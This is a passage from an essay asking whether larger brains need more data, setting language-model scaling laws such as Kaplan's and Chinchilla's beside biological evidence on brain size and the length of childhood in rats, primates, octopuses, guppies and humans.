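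The measure of the juvenile period, s × v, leaves out any second round of learning that an individual does alone, so a species in which s is 0 scores zero even though it always learns twice. Among the mainly asocial species, the correlation of −0.53 means only that those with larger brains learned less from adults other than their parents. The negative correlations therefore don't mean that large-brained asocial animals stop learning sooner. The simulation also can't show how the hours of a real childhood change with brain size, because every simulated life has the same two stages.

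Among the mainly social learners, brain size correlated much more closely with group size (0.72) and with the amount of knowledge (0.99). The correlation with knowledge is partly built in, because brain size caps knowledge, but no rule in the simulation directly links brain size to group size. The correlation with group size fits the idea that larger brains got denser data, filling up mainly because there was more to learn from the group and much less because of extra rounds of learning.

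Knowledge rarely accumulated beyond what one individual could have discovered. Such accumulation required nearly perfect copying if everyone began as an asocial learner, but it could happen under a wide range of conditions if everyone began as a social learner and copies kept more than about 85% of the original knowledge.

In the simulation, brain size also fell for a time when social learners took over from asocial ones, because social learners could copy what asocial learners knew without needing the brainpower to work it out themselves. Brain size began to rise again once social learners were in the majority. Better data could therefore substitute for a larger brain at first, and only later made a larger brain advantageous.

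## Does a larger network need more data?

The argument from genome size barely limits how much data a larger brain might need. Machine learning offers a more exact answer. Engineers have measured how a language model's performance depends on its size and the amount of its training data, and found that the best way to use more computation is to increase both by about the same factor. If brains follow the same rule, an animal with ten times the synapses should get about ten times the experience.

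For that to follow, performance has to improve with both size and data, with diminishing returns to each. The computation needed for training has to be proportional to size multiplied by data, and whoever does the training has to have a limited amount of computation and use it well. All this has to hold for evolution and brains as well as for engineers and networks. The evidence about networks is good. The case for extending the argument to brains is much weaker, mostly because an animal's synapses and experience don't draw on a single supply of computation.

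### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When text was scarce, larger networks overfitted and gained little from their extra parameters. To keep that penalty too small to notice, the amount of data had to grow as

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

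where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A network eight times larger therefore needs about five times the data.

The same paper concludes that, to make the best use of ten times the compute, an engineer should make the network about five times larger and use only about twice the data. D then grows as N^0.37. This exponent is half the 0.74 for avoiding overfitting.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the small size of the earlier networks, many of which had under 100 million parameters, and partly to the training schedule. Training normally makes large adjustments to the parameters early on and small ones towards the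 end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so their results for short training came from partway through long runs, when the adjustments were still large, and were worse than a run planned to be short would have produced.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule by training a large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

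### Twenty tokens per parameter

One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the loss L, the measure of how badly a network predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text can't be predicted exactly. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

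For Gopher, the size penalty is 0.05 and the data penalty is 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and the loss is 1.94. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss, but its extra data lowers the loss by more.

The best split for a given amount of compute follows from the cost, C = 6ND. Because the cost is a product, making the network 1% larger costs the same as adding 1% more data. An engineer should therefore shift compute from one to the other until a 1% increase in either would reduce the loss by the same amount. Increasing N by 1% cuts the size penalty by about α%, and increasing D by 1% cuts the data penalty by about β%, so at the best split

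α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Gopher was a long way from this point, since 1% more data would have helped it about four times as much as 1% more parameters. Solving for D gives

D ∝ N^(α/β) = N^(0.34/0.28) ≈ N^1.2

The exponent is close to 1 because the penalties for limited size and limited data shrink at similar rates as N and D grow. If the data penalty shrank much faster than the size penalty, the best D would grow far more slowly than N.

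The familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the other two methods, not from this formula. Those methods compare training runs more directly and give exponents of almost exactly 1. By the most direct method, a network with 1 billion parameters should get 20 billion tokens, and one with 1 trillion parameters about 21 trillion. The formula gives 27 tokens per parameter for the smaller network and 94 for the larger one. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the trend bends slightly toward smaller networks and more data as compute increases, which makes any extrapolation to a brain-sized network doubtful.

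### What has changed since 2022

The equal split is still the usual rule of thumb, but the fitted formula is less certain than it first looked. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for how the best network size grows with compute. Their formula gave an extremely narrow range (0.454 to 0.455), which didn't overlap with the range from their most direct method (0.488 to 0.502). At least one of those ranges must be too narrow, unless the methods measure different things. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and re-examined the formula's stated precision. For comparisons with brains, it seems reasonable to assume that the best amount of data grows as network size to the power of 1, give or take 0.2.

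Engineers have also changed their goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users also has to pay to run its model, and a small model is cheaper to run. Many developers therefore train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A brain also needs energy throughout its owner's life, so the same reasoning could favour a smaller brain with more experience.

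A third change is repetition. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their networks on less than one epoch of data, so their law covers only fresh text. When networks train repeatedly on the same text, larger ones overfit after fewer passes. This matters for an animal that walks the same paths every day.

### A brain twice the size

In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) applies the scaling laws to people by comparing a person with a normal brain to one with a brain twice as large. He notes that training compute grows as the square of network size, so if a normal brain takes 15 years to train, the larger one would take four times as long, or 60 years. He adds that networks improve little during most of their training and rapidly near the end, so the person with the larger brain would be less capable for the first 40 or 50 years. Evolution may therefore have had no practical way to double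 the size of the human brain, although Gros allows that the brain's energy needs may have set the limit instead.

The square is right for compute but not for years. It has one factor of N because a larger network needs more data, and another because each piece of data passes through more parameters. On a fixed set of chips, both make training slower. But a brain with twice the synapses has twice the hardware, because each synapse handles its own signals at the same time as all the others. So

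time ∝ compute ÷ speed ∝ N² ÷ N = N

and the larger brain would need 30 years. An engineer who doubled the network, the data and the number of chips would also wait twice as long, not four times. (This correction is an inference from Gros's own premises, not a published result. It also assumes that a larger brain takes in data at the same rate per hour, which is roughly what the evidence on vision suggests.)

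Thirty years depends on data growing exactly in step with size. With the other exponents, the answer would be:

| Data grows as | Basis | Years to train |
|---|---|---|
| N^0.37 | Kaplan and colleagues, best use of compute | 19 |
| N^0.74 | Kaplan and colleagues, avoiding overfitting | 25 |
| N | Hoffmann and colleagues, direct methods | 30 |
| N^1.2 | Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 34 |

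Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a rough check. A human brain has about three times as many neurons, and chimpanzees first give birth at about 13. If training time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, humans would first give birth at about 39, and if it grew as the square of that number, at about 117. Humans actually first give birth at about 19. Either people get much less data than the rule prescribes for brains of their size, or the rule for artificial networks doesn't apply to brains.

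There are also problems with the claim about decades of poor performance. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger network trained on the same amount of data has a smaller size penalty and the same data penalty, so it never performs worse than a smaller one. Language models also tend to improve fastest at the beginning of training. Some small networks improve suddenly after a long plateau, but this is unusual.

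An experiment with light gives some idea of how much more training a network needs when the hardware grows along with it. In *Reservoir-size dependent learning in analogue neural networks*, Porte, Andreoli and colleagues (2019) built a network of up to 961 artificial neurons whose signals all travelled at once as laser light. To train it to predict a chaotic sequence, they flipped tiny mirrors that determined which neurons contributed to the output. The number of training steps needed to reach the best performance grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons, N, scaling as N^1.08.

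The larger networks took more steps because the program tested one mirror at a time, so the increase doesn't support 30 years over 60. Each step flipped one mirror and kept the change only if the prediction improved, with a preference for mirrors the program hadn't tried recently. With 961 mirrors to try, it took about 961 steps. Networks of every size used the same 200 data points, so the larger ones needed more steps but no more data. A brain that adjusts many synapses at once wouldn't face the same delay.

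### Paying for size and data separately

According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger network gains no more from an extra data point than a small one does, because the loss includes separate penalties for size and data that are added together. Going from 10 billion to 20 billion tokens reduces the loss by 0.11, whether the network has 100 million parameters or a billion. A large network also doesn't need a minimum amount of data before it can match a small one. Size and data are linked only through the compute budget, because each additional parameter increases the computation needed to process every token.

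This independence was an assumption, not something that Hoffmann and colleagues set out to test. They chose the form of the data penalty partly because, in theory, the speed at which this type of training converges shouldn't depend on the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a different formula, in which the two penalties interact:

L = [(N₀/N)^0.74 + D₀/D]^0.103

with N₀ = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D₀ = 1.8 × 10¹³. Here, going from 10 billion to 20 billion tokens reduces the loss by 0.013 for a network with 100 million parameters but by 0.046 for one with a billion. The larger network benefits more than three times as much, because the smaller one is held back mainly by its size.

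It is hard to choose which of the two formulas to apply to a brain, because they come from different kinds of experiment. Kaplan and colleagues fitted theirs to networks that trained on a limited supply of text until they stopped improving, while Hoffmann and colleagues' networks kept receiving fresh text. An animal's experience partly resembles both, since it is limited by the animal's lifespan and often repetitive but never repeats exactly.

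Even if the additive formula is right for brains, an animal's costs are different from an engineer's. It pays for synapses mainly in energy and for data mainly in years of growing up. Suppose that each additional synapse costs r, each additional unit of data costs q, and reducing the loss by one unit is worth v, all measured in expected offspring. If the costs simply add up, the animal does best when

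v × αA/N^(α+1) = r and v × βB/D^(β+1) = q

N doesn't appear in the equation for D. If food became more plentiful, r would fall and larger brains would become advantageous, but the best length of youth would stay the same. If predators became rarer, q would fall and a longer youth would become advantageous without any change in the brain. Under these conditions, the argument from a shared compute budget gives no reason to expect larger brains to get more data.

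Larger brains could still have more data in practice. If intelligence is worth more to some species than to others, those species have a higher v, which increases both N and D. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, D would then grow as N to the power (1 + α)/(1 + β), or about 1.05. A biologist comparing such species would find data growing almost in proportion to brain size, even though having a larger brain didn't make any animal need more data. Finding this pattern in nature therefore wouldn't confirm the argument from machine learning.

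The burdens of a larger brain and a longer childhood may not be fully separate either. A larger brain uses more energy each day, so the energy it uses over childhood depends on its size multiplied by time, just as the computation for training a network depends on its size multiplied by the amount of data. How strongly this ties data to size depends on whether feeding the brain is a large part of the burden of another year of youth, or a small part compared with the risk of dying before having offspring.

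### Size and training in vision models

Some evidence on whether size and training interact comes from networks that process images. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, varying the number of parameters, the length of training and the kind of training image. They then showed the same photographs to the models and to people in brain scanners, and measured how well a model's internal activity predicted a person's brain activity.

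Larger models matched the brain slightly better. The average correlation rose from 0.096 to 0.107 as the models grew about 50-fold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Most of the improvement was in areas far from the primary visual cortex, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. These areas also took the most training to match. The largest models matched the brain best when they had trained longest on photographs of the human world. With 10 million training images of each kind, ordinary photographs produced a better match than satellite pictures or microscope images of cells.

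Raugel and colleagues conclude that all three factors matter and interact. Purely additive penalties fit this result less well than the idea that a larger brain benefits more from additional experience. But the study measured how closely models resemble a brain, not how well they see, and all the models belonged to one family.

More training in these experiments meant repeating images as well as adding new ones. The models of different sizes each processed about 20 billion images from a set of 1.7 billion, which works out to about 12 times per image on average. In the largest DINOv3, which had 7 billion parameters, the average match with the brain reached half its final value after about 800 million images, before the model could have completed one pass through the set. Much of the later improvement therefore came from repeated images. Counting images also ignores differences in their content,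 such as between a street and a satellite picture.

### Larger networks learn more from each example

Larger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance. Kaplan and colleagues found this across the whole range of sizes they trained. In their fit, a network 2.2 times larger than the one that needs the least compute reaches the same loss in 45% fewer steps, using 20% more compute. An animal that has to find food or recognise a predator by a certain age might therefore do so sooner with a larger brain, other things being equal.

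The additive formula gives a similar result, but it limits the reduction in data to a factor of about four. A network with twice Chinchilla's parameters could match its loss with about 30% less data. Even an infinitely large network, which would have no size penalty, would need 23% of Chinchilla's data, or about 320 billion tokens.

That is far too little to explain why people need so few words. A 12-year-old has heard about 100 million. With 100 million tokens and 10¹² parameters, the formula gives a loss of 4.09, more than twice Chinchilla's. Raising the parameters to 10¹⁵, the high estimate for a brain's synapses, lowers the loss only to 4.06. Hoffmann and colleagues' networks trained on at least 5 billion tokens, so this is a long extrapolation. Still, if the formula is even roughly right at this scale, a thousand times more synapses would barely help a child who has heard so little language,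 and the explanation must be something else, such as inherited expectations, other senses or a better way of learning.

### Oversized brains

The essayist Gwern thinks size could be most of the explanation, if brains train in a way that engineers hardly ever use. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he describes as speculative, he starts by asking why intelligent animals tend to have long childhoods. Larger networks learn more from each example, and brains are larger than any ordinary network, so these animals ought to learn very fast.

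His answer builds on an effect called grokking. Researchers trained a small network on a simple arithmetic problem. It soon memorised all its training examples but failed on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it sometimes began to get new ones right too, because it had switched from memorised answers to a general method. Gwern suggests that a vastly oversized network could make this switch across many skills at once. Engineers would train it on a small, varied dataset and repeatedly raise and lower the size of its adjustments, to keep knocking it out of solutions based on memorising. He calls this catapulting. Such a network would forget most of what it saw, perform badly for a long time and eventually generalise well.

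If he is right, a larger brain would need more time but not more data. It would use the extra years to reprocess what the animal had already experienced, partly during sleep. The data exponent would then be positive if data is measured in hours, but perhaps zero if it is measured in distinct experiences.

The evidence is a set of odd facts that the idea would explain. People remember little of what they read but apply what they learn widely, while the reverse is more or less true of language models. Some savants can recite whole books but struggle to explain a proverb. The brain has roughly a thousand times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, but people don't seem to know a thousand times as much as GPT-3. Children who lose half of their brain early in life can still develop surprisingly well, which suggests that the brain has a lot of spare capacity. Image classifiers make absurd mistakes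 after changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice, and one theoretical analysis suggests that they would need at least a hundred times more parameters to resist such changes.

Each of these has other possible explanations. For instance, many savants have brain injuries or other abnormalities, and there are only about a hundred well-described cases. Gwern also ran no experiments of his own. The results on repeated text are some evidence against his proposal, since larger networks overfitted sooner. But strong weight decay removed much of that overfitting, and his proposal includes heavy regularization of this kind. The calculation with 10¹⁵ parameters doesn't refute him either, because its formula describes ordinary training and he proposes a different kind.

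Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would train small language models in the usual way and by catapulting, and compare them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, where memorised shortcuts fail. If he is right, the catapulted models should improve faster as they get larger, even if they do worse on average at first, and researchers should find a proper method of calculation in their parameters. A second test would be to train a small image classifier for a long time on the same unusual schedule and see whether it resists deceptive images, which few other theories predict. The full-scale version would need a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, trained on about as many words as a child hears.

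Success on any of these tests would show that the recipe works in machines. To learn something about brains, researchers would also have to hold the data fixed while they made the networks larger, and count the passes each one needed to reach its best performance. If larger networks kept improving and needed more passes over the same data to do so, it would be easier to believe that larger-brained animals need a longer youth even if they have no more data to learn from.

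## Do larger-brained animals have longer childhoods?

Across mammals as a whole, species with larger brains take longer to grow up. A rat can breed at about three months and a person at about 13 years, and the person has 430 times as many neurons.

So larger-brained mammals do have more time to learn before they breed, but their brains may not be the reason. Large brains usually come in large bodies, and an elephant grows up more slowly than a mouse partly because its body has much more growing to do. The reason matters a great deal for predicting how much experience a rat with twice the synapses would get, though not for working out how much a rat or a person has had. The evidence about the reason is much weaker than the evidence that larger-brained mammals take longer to mature.

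### A slope through four species

| | Neurons | Female sexual maturity | Neurons ÷ rat's | Age ÷ rat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 200 million | 0.25 years | 1 | 1 |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 3.4 years | 32 | 14 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 9.2 years | 140 | 37 |
| Human | 86 billion | 13 years | 430 | 52 |

The ages are rounded figures from AnAge, a database of animal ageing and life histories. In a straight-line fit to the logarithms of neuron number (N) and age at maturity, age grows as N^0.67 across these four species, so a species with ten times as many neurons takes nearly five times as long to mature. Rats are awake for about 11 hours a day and people for 16, which raises the exponent for waking hours before maturity to about 0.73.

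The line accounts for 99% of the variation, which sounds better than it is. Any two points fix a line, so four points leave only two to show how far off it might be, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.91. Even that interval assumes four independent species, and three of these are primates. Small changes to the data also move the slope:

| Species and ages used | Slope |
|---|---|
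| All four, as above | 0.67 |
| Rat matures at 50 days, not 90 | 0.78 |
| Chimpanzee matures at 7 years | 0.66 |
| Without the human | 0.73 |
| Without the rat | 0.52 |
| African elephant added | 0.56 |
| Human and chimpanzee only | 0.31 |

The elephant is the worst fit. The original line predicts that an animal with its 257 billion neurons would mature at about 35 years, but elephants mature at about 10. Counting synapses instead of neurons would also lower the slope. If a human has 1,500 times as many synapses as a rat, the exponent between those two species is 0.54, compared with 0.65 for neurons.

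There is also reason to doubt that one line fits all mammals. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, shows that brain size rises with body size along different lines in different groups. When he fitted a single line to insectivores and monkeys together, the largest-brained monkeys seemed to have small brains for their bodies, and the smallest-brained insectivores seemed to have large ones. A slope from rat to human could similarly mix how childhood changes with brain size among primates with how primates differ from rodents in general. The drop from 0.67 to 0.52 without the rat is consistent with this.

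### Cortical neurons and the octopus

Herculano-Houzel (2019), in *Longevity and sexual maturity vary across species with number of cortical neurons*, used a far larger dataset of more than 700 bird and mammal species. Age at maturity, maximum lifespan and years lived after maturity all correlated mainly with the number of neurons in the cortex, or in the equivalent part of a bird's brain. Body mass and metabolic rate also correlated with all three, but differently in each group of animals, and she found that neuron numbers could account for those differences. By her figures, humans mature and die at about the ages expected of an animal with 16 billion cortical neurons, so the long human childhood needs no special explanation.

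The elephant is also less puzzling if we count only cortical neurons, because it has about a third as many as a human does. But researchers had counted neurons in only a small fraction of the 700 species, so the result is less certain than it would be with counts for all of them. It is also a correlation, and the number of cortical neurons could simply be a better marker than body mass for some other factor that slows development.

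People often bring up the octopus as a counterexample. The common octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than twice as many as a rat, and dies after a year or two. A marmoset, a small monkey with about 630 million, can live for more than 20 years.

That is a problem for a general link between neurons and lifespan, but much less of one for a link between neurons and length of childhood. An octopus breeds once and then dies, so it spends nearly its whole life growing up. The line through the four mammals predicts that an animal with the octopus's 500 million neurons would mature at about six months, and a common octopus takes roughly a year. About two thirds of its neurons are in its arms, so the fairer comparison may be with a rat, which matures in three months. Octopuses are also cold-blooded and develop faster in warm water, so their development times are hard to compare with a mammal's.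 Still, the octopus shows that an animal can learn to solve mazes and open jars within about a year, with no parent to learn from.

### Taking body size out

To separate the effect of brain size from that of body size, biologists check whether species with large brains for their size also mature late for their size. Most of these studies are on primates, and their results conflict.

Walker, Burger and colleagues (2006), in *Evolution of brain size and juvenile periods in primates*, compared 67 nonhuman primate species. For each species, they estimated how much later females first reproduce, and how much larger their brains are, than body size, lifespan, diet, group size and home range would predict. These two differences had a correlation of 0.38, so each accounted for about 14% of the variation in the other.

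But related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so 30 species of Old World monkey aren't 30 independent tests. A method called independent contrasts accounts for this by testing whether, each time two lineages split, the one that evolved a larger brain also evolved later reproduction. This gave a correlation of −0.21, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Walker and colleagues concluded that brain size and the juvenile period may not have evolved closely together.

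Their test may have been too strict. If large brains help animals live longer, and long-lived animals can start breeding later, then adjusting for lifespan removes part of the effect they were looking for. In a sample of only 23 species, they also found a strong link between late reproduction and the size of the neocortex outside the main visual area, relative to the rest of the brain.

A study of 28 primate species in the wild reached the opposite conclusion. Duke University's *Slowly Developing Primates Definitely Not Dim-Witted* (2008) reports that brain size predicted the length of immaturity far better than body size did. Carel van Schaik, one of the researchers, attributed earlier contradictory results to datasets that mixed wild animals with captive ones, which tend to grow up faster. That criticism is fair, since an error of a year or two could easily hide a modest effect. But the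 sample included humans, represented by the Ache, who foraged in the forests of Paraguay. Humans have the largest brains and the latest maturity of the 28 species, so they could have had a large influence on the result.

In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) examined how much these results depend on the analyst's choices. They took six traits that researchers often use to explain primate brain size, including age at female sexual maturity, and tried all 63 possible combinations on data from 40 species. Every model also included body weight. Age at maturity appeared in 32 of the models, and in 30 of them it had no significant link with total brain size. For the neocortex, the link was not significant in 21 of the 32.

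They also repeated older analyses with more data. A published link between the length of the juvenile period and the size of the non-visual neocortex, much like the one Walker and colleagues found, was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for "Dunbar's number", the size of social group that human brains are claimed to handle, fell from about 150 people to 22, with a 95% range from far below one person to more than 300 million.

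Failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists, especially with 40 species and body weight already explaining over 90% of the differences in brain size. In the models that Wartel and colleagues found to fit best, doubling the age at maturity was associated with a brain about 12% larger and a neocortex about 20% larger in animals of the same weight, though only the neocortex result was statistically significant. So brain size may well have an effect beyond that of body size, but the primate data can't show how large it is.

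Correcting for body size can also mislead, because the number of parameters to train depends on the whole brain, whatever the size of the body. Walker and colleagues quote a ranking of 100 primates by brain size relative to body size, in which capuchin and squirrel monkeys come just after humans, while chimpanzees come 57th and gorillas 86th. Yet a gorilla has several times as many neurons as a capuchin. Relative brain size still helps explain why an animal grows up slowly.

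### Learning, growing or just being large

Biologists have three main explanations for why large brains and long childhoods go together.

On the needing-to-learn hypothesis, a large brain is useful only once there is something in it, and animals with complicated lives delay breeding until they have the skills. If so, at least some vital skills should reach adult level only shortly before first reproduction. (In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation of brains and culture, such a link appeared only when the sample included species that learn almost entirely from others.)

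The rival hypothesis is that childhood is long because young animals need time to grow. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy and is easily harmed by shortages, so a growing animal supplies its brain first and the rest of its body grows more slowly. A female would then have learned her skills well before she first breeds but keep growing until about that time. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, count this slower development as one of the disadvantages of a large brain.

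In the third explanation, the brain has no role. The biologist Eric Charnov proposed that the risk of death sets how long an animal can afford to grow, and that its body size follows from this. Barrickman (2008), in *Evolutionary Relationship Between Life History and Brain Growth in Anthropoid Primates*, sets out his equation for growth, where W is body weight:

dW/dt = A × W^0.75

If every species starts growing independently at the same fraction of its adult weight, the time it takes to grow up is proportional to W^0.25 ÷ A, where W is adult weight and A is a growth coefficient, about 1.0 for most mammals and 0.42 for primates. A woman weighs about 200 times as much as a rat, so her weight alone would make her childhood 3.8 times as long. The lower primate coefficient multiplies this by 2.4, which would make her childhood about nine times as long as a rat's, but it is actually 52 times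 as long.

By this equation, body size therefore explains some but not most of the gap between rats and people. It is also a poor predictor among the apes, since gorillas are heavier than people but start breeding years earlier.

Charnov's equation also doesn't explain why primates have such a low coefficient. Barrickman thinks large brains are the cause. She measured brain and body growth in 13 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, and found that species with more extensive brain growth had slower body growth as juveniles and matured later. Charnov and a colleague objected to this kind of argument because snakes and lizards also have low coefficients, despite their small brains. This shows that something other than a large brain can slow growth, but it doesn't rule out that large brains slow it too.

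Some evidence contradicts the simplest version of the idea that larger-brained animals have longer childhoods because their brains need time to grow. Barrickman also measured three lemur species at Duke University. The aye-aye, which has the largest brain of the three, grew brain tissue fastest, and the demands of brain growth didn't seem to limit how fast the lemurs' bodies grew. But the study covered only three species, and well-fed captive animals may not face the same trade-offs as wild ones.

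Chimpanzees reach adult brain size somewhere between the ages of 2 and 5, according to *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, but have their first young at about 13. The energy needed to grow the brain can't directly explain such a long delay, though a fully grown brain still uses energy, which may slow the body's development for years afterwards.

### When young primates learn to use their hands

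Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2020), in *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny*, studied skills directly by watching 128 captive primates of 36 species handle food over seven years. They followed each animal from its first week of life until it could do everything that adults of its species do. The skills ranged in difficulty from grabbing an item with one whole hand to handling several objects at once, which tool use requires. They appeared in the same order in 35 of the 36 species. The exception was a gibbon species, whose hands have evolved mainly for swinging from branches.

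Larger-brained species reached adult skill later. The age at which they reached it grew as brain volume to the power of 0.61, and brain size accounted for 43% of the variation between species. If brain mass scales with neuron count as it does in primates, the exponent for neuron count would be about 0.67. This exponent happens to match the slope through the four species, though the two measure different stages of life.

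Heldstab and colleagues then asked whether larger-brained species start later, have more to learn or learn more slowly. These species were older when they first grabbed food with one hand, but how quickly they moved from one skill to the next was unrelated to brain size. This suggests that larger-brained primates acquire these skills later mainly because they start later.

The study measured pace against the logarithm of age, so two species can develop at the same pace but take different numbers of days. Suppose one species begins at 30 days old and masters its last skill at 120 days. A larger-brained species that begins at 90 days and moves at the same pace on a logarithmic scale will finish at 360 days. Both finish at four times their starting age, but the first takes 90 days and the second takes 270. The equal pace is therefore compatible with larger-brained animals getting much more experience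 before they master the same skill, but it doesn't show whether they need more practice than other primates.

In 34 of the 36 species, the young reached adult skill at handling food before or around weaning. The juvenile period only begins at weaning, so most primates don't seem to need it to learn this skill.

### Orangutans and capuchins

Handling food in a zoo is easier than finding it in a forest. Two field studies tested the needing-to-learn hypothesis on wild primates with long childhoods. One found evidence for it, and the other found evidence against it.

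Orangutans breed later than any other primate except humans. *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations* (Schuppli, Forss and colleagues, 2016) compared 26 young orangutans with their mothers, half of them in Borneo and half in Sumatra. Orangutans have a lot to learn. A female at the Bornean site eats at least 170 different foods, and the Sumatran animals also use sticks to get at insects and seeds. Young orangutans spend much of their time alone soon after weaning, so they can't rely on others to show them where the food is.

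Young orangutans still had their foraging skills well before they bred. By the time they stopped nursing, at about 6 to 9 years old, they ate much the same range of foods as their mothers. They were soon as quick as adults with easy foods, and the ones living independently were quicker than their mothers. They took several more years to match adults with difficult foods, but always did so before the usual age of first birth, 13 to 16. Their bodies kept growing until about that age. Schuppli and colleagues concluded that growth explains the length of an orangutan's youth better than learning does.

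Learning may still determine when orangutans stop nursing. The Sumatran population has a more complex diet than the Bornean one, and its young reached adult feeding speeds two to three years later and were weaned later.

Capuchins are small monkeys with large brains for their size. They have only a little over half as many neurons as macaques, but white-faced capuchins don't usually breed until they are six or seven, which is years after macaques can. Eadie (2015), in *Ontogeny of Foraging Competence in Capuchin Monkeys*, timed 49 wild white-faced capuchins in Costa Rica as they fed on fruit, and measured how many bites each one swallowed relative to the time it spent searching, picking and preparing. Younger monkeys did about as well as adults with easy fruits, but with difficult ones every younger age group, including the one just short of breeding age, managed only 30 to 41% of the adult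 rate.

Either strength or skill could explain this, so Eadie made two more comparisons. Adult males weigh nearly 50% more than adult females, but both ate difficult fruits at the same rate. Females aged five to seven are close to full size, but they ate these fruits at only 34% of the adult female rate. This suggests that practice matters more than strength. However, the second comparison just missed statistical significance, and there were only six monkeys of either sex in that age group.

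Both studies could be right about their own species. A long youth might give one animal time to learn and another time to grow, which would help to explain why researchers comparing dozens of primates keep failing to find a single cause. Eadie claims only that capuchins may have evolved a long youth in order to learn. An animal that grows up slowly for some other reason could use the extra years to learn to eat fruits that take a lot of practice.

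The choice between the two hypotheses matters for estimating how much data a brain needs, but not how much it receives. Only the needing-to-learn hypothesis gives a reason to think that larger brains need longer childhoods, and orangutans, which have one of the longest childhoods, are evidence against that hypothesis.

### Different brains, same childhood

Species that differ in brain size usually also differ in length of childhood, body and diet, which makes it hard to tell how much a longer childhood contributes. Chiappa, Singh and Pellicer (2018), in *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task*, compared 31 species of birds and mammals on a test of self-control. The animal sees food inside a transparent tube and has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for it. Species whose young depend on their parents for longer, relative to the species' lifespan,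 did better, and this accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance. But coyotes, which nurse for six weeks, succeeded 95% of the time, while squirrel monkeys, which nurse for 25 weeks, succeeded only 34% of the time. Species with larger brains also do better on this test, and Chiappa and colleagues didn't include brain size in their analysis, so it could explain some of the effect.

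Comparing members of one species avoids some of these problems. Human brains vary in volume by about 10% either side of the average, and there is no sign that people with larger brains spend more years growing up and learning. Men have larger brains than women on average and reach puberty a year or two later, so careful studies adjust for sex. In effect, N varies between people while D stays roughly constant.

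People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. The largest review, by Pietschnig, Gerdes and colleagues (2022), covers 194 samples with more than 26,000 people, and most reasonable ways of analysing them give a correlation in the mid-0.20s. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019), a preregistered analysis of more than 13,000 British adults, found 0.19. With a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, and people with brains 10% larger than average would score about 3.6 IQ points higher on average. The correlation also holds between siblings, so differences between families, such as nutrition that might improve both brains and scores, can't fully explain it.

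This is modest evidence that a larger brain can benefit from its extra synapses without a matching increase in data. If it couldn't, people with larger brains and ordinary childhoods should do no better than anyone else. The results look more like Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for artificial networks, in which a larger network does slightly better on the same data. But a 10% difference in brain size between people may not be a good guide to the threefold difference between humans and chimpanzees. Willemet warns that some of the factors that make brains differ within a species don't explain the differences between species, and a person with a larger brain may not have proportionally more neurons or synapses.

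Biologists have bred guppies for brain size. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes six laboratory lines, three bred for large brains relative to body size and three for small ones. The large-brained and small-brained lines differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations and by up to 14% after three. In an earlier experiment with these lines, large-brained females did better at a task that involved telling two symbols from four.

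Kotrschal and colleagues raised 72 newborn guppies in separate tanks on the same feeding routine. Large-brained females grew more slowly than small-brained ones over the first ten weeks, which cover the juvenile period, but their body sizes did not differ by age two. The fish had no parents to teach them and no difficult food to master, so the large-brained females can't have grown slowly to allow time for such learning. This fits the hypothesis that a brain that uses a lot of energy slows the body's growth. Unlike the comparisons between species, this evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately changed brain size.

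The males fit less well, because large-brained males grew as fast as small-brained ones even though breeding for large brains shrank males' guts by 20%, compared with 8% in females. The experiment recorded growth but not the age at which the fish began to breed. In guppies that age depends strongly on body size, so large-brained females may well start later, but even for them a longer childhood is an inference.

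## What a longer childhood costs, and whether brains get too little experience

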